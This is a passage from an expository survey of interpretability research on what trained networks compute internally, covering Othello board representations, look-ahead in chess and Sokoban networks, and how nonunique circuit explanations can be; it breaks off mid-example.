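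The two papers disagreed partly about what an explanation has to do. Alternative weights are a serious problem if an explanation has to be the only possible account of the output, but they matter much less if it only has to describe what one particular network did. Even in the second case, the weights show only where a head gets its information.

Researchers now mostly use attention patterns to form hypotheses, which they then test with interventions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads attend strongly to "Mary" and raise that name's score. Others also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. The two kinds of head look alike on a plot of attention weights, so the researchers could tell them apart only by checking what each head added to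 the output.

Attention weights do have an advantage over eye movements, because they are part of the computation. A head that gives a token zero weight takes nothing from that position, whereas a person can use a remembered number without looking at it. The token's information may still reach the head indirectly, because earlier layers can copy it to other positions. Researchers can check for this by blocking and patching connections, as Darade and Thorat did in their base-conversion networks.

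## The board inside a network that predicts Othello moves

Attention weights show where a network gets its information, but not what it builds from it. The best-known example of a network building something absent from its training data comes from the board game Othello.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, and the legal moves depend on the current colors.

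In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no information about the board, the colors or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

The network could have memorized games, so Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time. This result rules out memorizing whole games, but not learning many narrow rules. The same short lines of discs appear after every opening, so narrow rules about them would still work in games that open with C5.

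### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. They tried linear probes, which only take weighted sums, and nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks themselves. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
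| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* objects that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to work out the board on its own, so the probe might be doing the computation rather than the network. The untrained network is a good control for this, and the same kind of probe did badly on it, so training must have put the information into a much more accessible form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, where "mine" is the color of the player about to move. A linear probe using these labels got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75.0% using black and white labels.

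The labels matter so much because the players alternate. A disc labeled "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's turn. To recover the color, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do that. The objection to nonlinear probes was therefore partly right, because the probe did some of the computation, but only a small final conversion from ownership to color.

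A simple probe can score well even if the network doesn't track flips, the moves' changes to the colors of discs already on the board. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) ignored all flips and predicted the board from facts such as who played on a square and how long ago, with about 80% accuracy. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5% in Garg's replication, so its score is not evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which closes more than 90% of the gap between the no-flips prediction and a perfect score.

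### Changing the board

Li and colleagues edited this board to test whether the network uses it. They chose one disc in a mid-game position and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that disc changed to the opposite color. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because those layers also use unedited information. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and extra moves.

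Without an edit, the predictions still matched the original board, so they contained 2.68 errors on average. The edit reduced this to 0.12. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially strong evidence because no sequence of moves in the training data leads to such a board.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", although discs never disappear in a real game.

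These experiments establish that the network encodes the board and that the encoded board affects its predictions as the rules of Othello require. But they don't show how the network computes the board from the list of moves, or how it finds the legal moves from the board. Any method that finds legal moves from the board would respond correctly to the edits.

More probes won't show which algorithm the network uses. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to several other language models, which makes it more likely that board representations are common in such networks but doesn't identify the algorithm. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained probes that distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, playing where no discs would flip, and playing out of turn. They didn't test whether those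 distinctions affect the network's predictions, and left that to later work.

### Why the network can't update the board move by move

A person following a game updates the board after each move, working out the board after move 20 from the board after move 19. A transformer can't do this for long, because each layer can only use what earlier layers produced at previous moves. If each update took one layer, an eight-layer transformer could track only eight moves, but a game can have 60.

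The network encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and Nanda and colleagues showed that this information affects its predictions. They called it a hint about how the network computes the board, but they did not work out the rest of the computation.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This remained true when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each move legal. Few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler method may often be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still worked at this stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggested that the network contains several circuits for predicting moves, or that it makes a quick initial prediction and then refines it using the board.

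### A rule for four squares

In 2024, researchers reported on an online forum that the network seems to compute the board state with many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. They traced one such rule to a neuron in the second layer. It is active when a player has just played on A4, at the edge of the board, and the next two squares in the line, B4 and C4, are occupied. The neuron then pushes the encoded states of B4, C4 and D4 toward the color of the player who just moved. A neuron in the first layer suppresses it if B4 is empty.

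Suppose black has just played on A4. The rule treats all three squares as black, which is sometimes right:

| B4, C4 and D4 before the move | After the move | Squares the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|
| White, white, black | Black, black, black | 3 |
| White, black, white | Black, black, white | 2 |
| Black, white, white | Black, white, white | 1 |

In the last row, nothing flips along this line, so A4 must have been legal because of another line. Other neurons then have to correct C4 and D4. The researchers found that the network reaches the right answer in such cases, but in a later layer. They also found that the rule does not apply to equivalent lines elsewhere on the board, whereas a general procedure for flipping discs would.

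The encoded states of many squares also switched back and forth in the early layers before settling, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up. But the researchers used a probe trained on a later layer, so some of the switching could come from the probe fitting the early layers badly.

They had more systematic evidence about how the network gets from the board to legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from the move's square contains one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns, or 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers found 610 neurons that were each active almost exactly when one of a particular set of these patterns was present. Neurons in three layers covered 75% of all the patterns.

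Ablating these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. The effect may be small because several neurons support the same move. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress legal moves. The researchers suggested that this suppression helps even out the probabilities, since the training games consisted of randomly chosen legal moves.

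*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) provides a stronger test of such rules. It describes neurons with decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about the board. When the trees replaced the neurons, the network kept most of its accuracy. But the neurons that fit this description best were in the later layers, and the early layers seemed to build the board in a more distributed way. How the network works out the board from past moves is therefore less well understood than how it uses the board to predict the next move.

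### Whether local rules count against a world model

The forum researchers called the network's method a "bag of heuristics", the same phrase Nikankin and colleagues used for arithmetic. Some people take this as evidence that the network has no *world model*, an internal model of the process that produced its data.

The phrase is misleading for legal moves, because the rules of Othello define a legal move by a list of patterns. An ordinary program would check these patterns one at a time in a loop, but a transformer has to check many at once, so even an exact procedure would need separate neurons for separate squares. A neuron that reliably detects one of these patterns implements part of the definition.

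The rule for A4 is different because it can be wrong about two squares out of three. But enough such rules can still produce an accurate board if they correct each other's errors, and the editing experiments show that the network uses this board. So the local rules are not evidence against the board, though they are evidence against the idea that the network learned one general procedure for flipping discs. The researchers had traced only one such rule in detail and could not exclude a general procedure alongside the rules.

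*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly holds that a network can have a world model that explains only part of its behavior. It cites the Othello network as an example that also relies on brittle heuristics.

To find out how general the network's method is, researchers could train it without any games in which discs flip along the line from A4, and then test it on such flips. A general procedure learned from other lines should still work there, whereas separate rules for each line should fail. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that the probe directions for different squares share structure, which gives some reason to expect partial success. But the network could represent the squares in a shared format and still use separate rules to update them.

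### Changing the rules of the game

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, asked when a network comes to use the board. They trained networks of the same design on standard Othello and three simpler games. In one simpler game, discs never change color. In another, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own color, without trapping anything. The third makes both changes.

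The researchers edited single discs in the network's representation of the board in two ways. One used a linear probe, much as before. The other trained a second small network to produce activations from a board, then replaced the original activations with its output. An edit scores +1 if the new predictions match the edited board and −1 if they still match the original. Probe scores run from 0, for guessing each square's most common state, to 1.

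| Game | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the network | Edit using the probe | Edit by overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The board is easiest to decode in the two games where editing it fails. With standard placement and no flips, each square gets the same color in every game, forming a checkerboard. A probe can learn those colors without information from the network, and the network never has to represent them.

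The third game is more surprising, because legal moves there still depend on the colors. Overwriting worked well (+0.86) only when Brodjian and colleagues trained the second network for one particular move number, so the network may use the colors but encode them differently as the game goes on. An edit can fail because the researchers used the wrong code or because the network doesn't use the information.

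In the standard game, both kinds of edit worked best about halfway through the network and failed in the later layers. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the early layers gather information from previous moves, the middle layers represent the board, and the later layers compute legal moves from it without using the earlier moves again. This is the best evidence so far for that order of steps. But it comes from positions after 20 moves, so it doesn't conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the order often changes after about move 30.

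In *MetaOthello* (2026), Brodjian and colleagues trained a single transformer on several variants of Othello and found that the variants largely shared one internal board. Using probes trained on one variant, they could edit the board in another.

### Testing what carries over to new tasks

If a network relies on the board, it should respond the same way to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Whether it does depends heavily on the training data. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on only about 140,000 championship games, and their best nonlinear probe read its board with a 9.4% error rate. But Cao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which such a network predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

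In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what networks carry over to new tasks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network further on 100 labeled move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked the network's predictions for new sequences. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. They scored each tendency from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

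They also trained networks on three simpler questions about the board: which color has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. For the transformer, the two kinds of test gave opposite results:

| Test | No previous training | Trained to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same label | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different board, different label | 0.843 | 0.624 |
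| Which color has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues emphasize the random labels and conclude that the networks don't use the board when they learn new tasks. They suggest that networks instead group boards with the same legal moves, since that is all they need to predict the next move. They found that networks gave more similar labels to different boards when those boards had the same legal moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

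The low score for different boards is weaker evidence than it looks. In a network that encodes the board square by square, two boards that differ by one disc have similar activations, so a small amount of training tends to produce the same prediction for both, even when their random labels differ. The transformer's score for different boards rose from 0.624 with 100 examples to 0.853 with 500.

A network that relies only on the board should score 1 for identical boards, so the actual score is harder to reconcile with such a network. The network's activations clearly contain other information, such as which discs have just flipped, and the new training can pick up on it. The test also used only the first ten moves of a game, where Nanda and colleagues suspected that the network may partly rely on memorized openings.

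Networks with better scores on random labels tended to do worse on the three simpler questions. Vafa and colleagues report the opposite, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores across all ten trained and untrained networks gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for accuracy. One extreme score, from an untrained network, contributes a lot to the last figure.

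In the paper's best-known result, which is about planets rather than Othello, a transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but after further training on forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The experiment left the reason unclear, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines it. In Othello, a useful control would be to train a simple model on the true board, using the same 100 random labels. If that model also gave similar labels to similar boards, the transformer's low score for different boards would be weak evidence about whether the transformer relies on the board.

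## Look-ahead in networks that play chess and Sokoban

The Othello network has to work out where the discs are now. A network that chooses good moves might also work out future positions. Researchers have looked for signs of this in networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

*Look-ahead* is an algorithm with roughly these steps:

1. Take a possible move.
2. Work out the position it would lead to, including the opponent's reply if there is one.
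3. Repeat this from the new position as often as needed.
4. Use the result to decide whether to make the first move.

*Search* does this for several possible moves and compares the results.

A network could also play well by recognizing patterns. A chess player who has seen many knight sacrifices may know that one works in a certain arrangement of pieces, and that a rook usually gives checkmate afterwards, without picturing the board after the sacrifice. In a network, such recognition would also produce activations that predict the rook move. The difference is that a network that looks ahead derives the rook move from the position after the sacrifice, while one that recognizes patterns derives both moves from the current position.

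### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The network learns to predict which moves the search will favor. It might do this by looking ahead itself or by recognizing positions where a certain move tends to work.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and scores a move using only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. They guessed that earlier layers also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

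The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have only one winning move. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%, because simple patterns might be enough to solve it. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

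For each puzzle, they made a second board by adding, removing or moving one piece, so that Leela no longer favored the winning move but the small network hardly reacted. They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

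One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues set that single attention weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

They also found heads whose attention follows the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece had little effect.

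Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations, given where the first move lands. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

### What pattern recognition could also produce

Suppose Leela has learned a pattern that calls for the knight sacrifice on g6. The pattern would have to include a clear path for the rook to h4, because the sacrifice is pointless otherwise. Disturbing the information at h4 would then lower the knight move's score, and some attention head would have to bring that information to g6. A probe could predict the rook move because that move nearly always follows this pattern. So the patching, L12H12 and probe results could all occur even if Leela never represents the board after the sacrifice.

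The choice of puzzles makes very simple patterns unlikely. But Leela's network has 109 million parameters, about 280 times as many as the small network, so it could store far more patterns.

The piece-movement heads are somewhat better evidence of look-ahead, because Leela seems to use the heads for rook moves on a square that the rook has not reached. Look-ahead predicts this kind of reuse. But the squares in line with h4 are the same in every position, so a network that relied on a learned pattern could use these heads too.

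Look-ahead should also include the opponent's reply. In 83% of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the rest, patching the reply's square had no unusual effect, and most of the other results were weaker. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to matter, or that the network may rate a move highly even if it misses the best reply.

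*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves. The attention head L12H12 seemed to respond to sequences in which both players move to the same square and the one who moved first then moves to another, whether the sequence began with the first move or the third. This would be expected of a general procedure, but not necessarily of separate memorized patterns.

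Cruz also tested puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disturbing the third move's square in one line of play often made Leela favor the other line. This suggests that the network considers both lines, but two competing patterns would have the same effect, because move probabilities must add up to 100%. Cruz concedes that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

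### Solutions that the last layers reject

Even if Leela does look ahead, it doesn't always play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favored. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not.

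Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three kinds of test on puzzles that Leela failed to solve and got similar results. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. In 68% of cases, Leela's final choice was a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

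They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead. The experiment supports this, but with the same change the network also solved 34.4% of another set of puzzles that no layer had solved. The change may therefore work partly by making the network more aggressive in general, which helps because puzzle solutions are often sacrifices.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in a stronger Leela network. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. Ablating a feature that detected one of the player's own pawns raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%. A program that checked the position after every legal move, and acted on the result, would never prefer another move to checkmate. So any look-ahead these networks do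 is not a systematic search that decides the output.

Lin and colleagues also found that the features that most affected the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average. We would expect low overlap if the network evaluated moves separately, but the network's design also encourages some separation because it computes each move's score from that move's own pair of squares.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

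In Sokoban, the player has no opponent and pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding it for progress, without giving it a model of the game or a search program. It solved 99% of new levels at the easiest of three difficulty settings. The researchers chose to judge planning by behavior alone, looking for success on new levels, learning from limited data, and better play with extra computing time.

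The network can use extra time because it has a memory. Before each move, it runs its three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. Researchers can give it more ticks by showing it the first position for several steps without carrying out its moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that six such steps increased its success rate by 4.7% (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

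This rules out the possibility that the network finishes its work in one pass. But several processes could explain why time matters, as with reaction times in memory search. Each layer passes detailed information only to nearby squares, so a network that just gathered clues from across the board could also benefit from more ticks.

Taufeeque and colleagues found more specific signs that the network uses the time to plan. When it lacked the extra time it needed to solve a level, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. It also sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, although each step carried a small penalty. Giving it six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of this pacing, so the network had probably been pacing to gain time.

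Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's memory than when given the level alone. They were nearly as accurate with activations from a single square as with those from a 3 × 3 patch, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

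The probes' predictions form routes between boxes and targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues give examples of routes that grow forward from boxes or backward from targets, and of routes that the network abandons when they turn out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans improved over those ticks as predictions of the agent's later behavior.

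It is hard to explain why routes appear to grow from both ends if the network recognizes a level and recalls a complete route. But they would also appear to grow this way if the network worked out each arrow separately and became confident sooner about squares near boxes and targets.

To test whether the plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's memory to mark squares on the short route as unused, and marked only the first step of the long route. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels where its own path was tested, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of levels where the box's path was tested. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. The network had to complete the long route on its own, so the edits seem to have changed the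 rest of the plan as well as the next move.

### How a route grows on a small grid

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then used the network's weights to explain how it builds these plans. Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel stores one number for every square of the board. In a "box right" channel, a high value at a square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels, 59 contain parts of planned paths.

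The layers update these maps with *kernels*, small grids of weights that combine the values at each square with those of its neighbors. Suppose that a box is at A1 and its target is at C3. There are walls below row 3 and to the right of column C, and the agent has enough room to get behind the box. The arrows show two equally short routes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | box ↓ → | → | ↓ |
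| 2 | ↓ | | ↓ |
| 3 | → | → | target |

In simplified form, the network finds and chooses a route like this:

1. Kernels that respond to the box raise "down" and "right" at A1. Kernels that respond to the target raise "right" at B3 and "down" at C2, where one push would finish the job.
2. Other kernels extend these paths in straight lines. "Down" at A1 raises "down" at A2, because the box would be there after the push. Working backward, "right" at B3 raises "right" at A3.
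3. Weaker kernels add turns. "Down" at A2 would bring the box to A3, so it raises "right" at A3 and joins the two halves of the route. The other route forms in the same way.
4. Negative values stop the routes at walls and targets. They cancel "down" at A3, for example, because the box can't go any further.
5. "Down" and "right" at A1 suppress each other until only one is left.

A small lead is enough to settle step 5. Suppose that "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and that each loses half of the other's value in every round. They are 0.55 and 0.40 after one round and 0.35 and 0.125 after two. After three, "right" is below zero.

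The same kernels can undo a route. If A3 is a wall, "down" at A2 becomes negative because that push is impossible. The backward kernel passes the negative value to "down" at A1, which leaves "right" with the higher value.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, as step 5 predicts. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, but erasing the 37 channels that aren't path channels lowered it by only 10.5%. They also found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they trained separately.

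The kernels connect every push to the pushes before and after it, so the arrows cannot each arise separately. They also encode where a box will be after a push, which is the second step of look-ahead and which a network that only recognized patterns would not need.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether strengthening the kernels would let the network solve larger levels. In the 2024 study, a version adapted to larger boards solved zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, no matter how much time it had. If paths fade as they get longer, stronger kernels should help. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 ones.

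### Whether the Sokoban network searches

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because the researchers found no sign that it assigned values to plans and compared them. The 2025 study describes a different kind of comparison, in which directions compete at individual squares. A shorter route usually connects the box and target first, so the network doesn't need to measure the routes.

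Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network develops several routes and chooses between them, somewhat like water finding the quickest way through a maze, but it doesn't seem to work out a complete future board for each route and compare the boards.

Planning also doesn't have to finish before the agent moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks with different numbers of layers. Its results suggest that networks with fewer layers plan less at each step but make up for it by continuing to plan over later steps. An incomplete plan when the agent starts moving is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't plan.

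### Why the Sokoban evidence is stronger

Most of the interventions in Leela made a good move look worse, which could happen for many reasons, while the edits in Sokoban made the agent carry out a particular plan it would not otherwise have chosen. The Sokoban researchers could also vary how long the network ran, whereas Leela's network runs only once for each position. Nobody has yet traced Leela's look-ahead through its weights in comparable detail.

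Cruz suggests testing Leela's network on chess with slightly different rules. Researchers could, for example, teach it a new way for knights to move, using only positions that it can solve in one move. The new rule should carry over to longer sequences if the network looks ahead by combining general knowledge of how pieces move, but if it relies on stored patterns for those sequences, it would have to learn them again.

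The account of the Sokoban network is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and their clearest examples follow a single box, although the network has to coordinate four. A stricter test would be to program the simplified algorithm, run it on thousands of levels and count how often it chooses the same routes as the network.

The network's design also suits Sokoban unusually well, because its memory has the same layout as the board and its kernels connect neighboring squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and in a network without this kind of memory, but they left open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

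## What searches find in very small and untrained networks

Researchers usually compare a few candidate algorithms and keep the one that fits a network best. They can check how many other explanations would have fit just as well when the network has only a few neurons, but not when it plays chess or Sokoban.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute logic gates and then searched exhaustively for explanations. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and its output. An explanation must specify which simpler gates the network combines and which neurons compute them. For instance, one neuron might compute "A or B" and another "not both A and B", and the output might be 1 when both neurons' results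 are 1.

In the first search, which started from circuits, Méloux and colleagues removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, ran what was left as a separate network, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate without contradicting its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

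In the second search, the researchers started from just two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

### How different the explanations are

Some of these explanations are nearly the same. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the last step. If P and Q are the values of the two neurons that feed the output, one reading is "not P" and the other is "Q and not P":

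| A | B | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings disagree only when P and Q are both 0, and no input produces that combination. Researchers can produce it by running the network on (1, 1) and patching in P from a run on (0, 1). "Not P" then predicts an output of 1, and "Q and not P" predicts 0. The first search used no such interventions, which partly explains why it found so many readings.

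The mappings in the second search had already passed intervention tests, but they overlap too. In the network with the 24 readings, 4 of 56 possible formulas for XOR had perfect mappings. Two of the four use the same neurons in the same way, except that 0 and 1 are swapped. The other two also differ from each other only by that swap, and both add a redundant step. By Buller's standard of matching intermediate states, the network has two candidate algorithms rather than four. The raw counts therefore overstate the problem, but perfect accuracy still did not single out one algorithm or one location for it.

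The counts rise quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened each layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates trained at once rose from one to four, then leveled off. This may be because a network with less spare capacity can be described in fewer ways. The implication for language models is unclear, because they learn a huge number of tasks but also have a huge number of neurons.

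Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search a network that large exhaustively, so they searched only its last few layers, which are very small. Those layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still did not single out one explanation. Compact proofs, which Wu and colleagues used for permutations, are stricter because the explanation has to account for the network's actual weights.

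### Mappings that do the work themselves

Each mapping in these searches tied an intermediate value to particular neurons. Real networks often spread a value over many neurons, so researchers usually train a mapping that recombines the activations, then look for the value in the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions it can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task.

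The main assumptions are that each layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it. The network also needs enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The proof works, roughly, because a flexible mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds a + b before adding c. If researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) and swap in the partial sum from (7, 5, 4), the output should be 12 + 3 = 15. Every input has its own activations, so the mapping can identify both inputs. The swap creates a combination of values that no real input produces, so the mapping can turn it into any activations, including ones that make the network output 15. With a different mapping, the same network would output 1 + 9 = 10, as expected if it adds b + c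 first.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that a mapping like this can be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Changing this variable should make the model predict the other name.

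Interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights when the mapping was an eight-layer neural network. These models can't do the task and so can't contain an algorithm for it, which means the mapping must have supplied the algorithm.

### Restricting the mapping

Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only *linear* mappings, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. We would expect this if linear mappings find something the model learned in training. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the mappings themselves may account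 for some of the accuracy.

A search restricted to linear representations could also miss a real algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but reports no known case in a large language model. A network trained on Othello games once seemed to represent the board nonlinearly, but the representation proved linear when researchers labeled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A representation may therefore seem nonlinear only because researchers chose the wrong labels.

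Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. The perfect scores on untrained models came from sentences that the mapping was not trained on, so an ordinary test set does not reveal the problem. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with entirely new names, accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently learned about particular names, whereas the hypothesized variable depends only on the order in which the names appear.

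### Patching through an unused pathway

Even a linear mapping can be misleading. Suppose a network copies its input to units 1 and 3, while unit 2 is always 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

A researcher guesses that the network represents its input as the sum of units 1 and 2. To test this, the researcher runs the network on the input 1 and changes that sum to 5, its value for the input 5. The patch divides the change equally between the two units:

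| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

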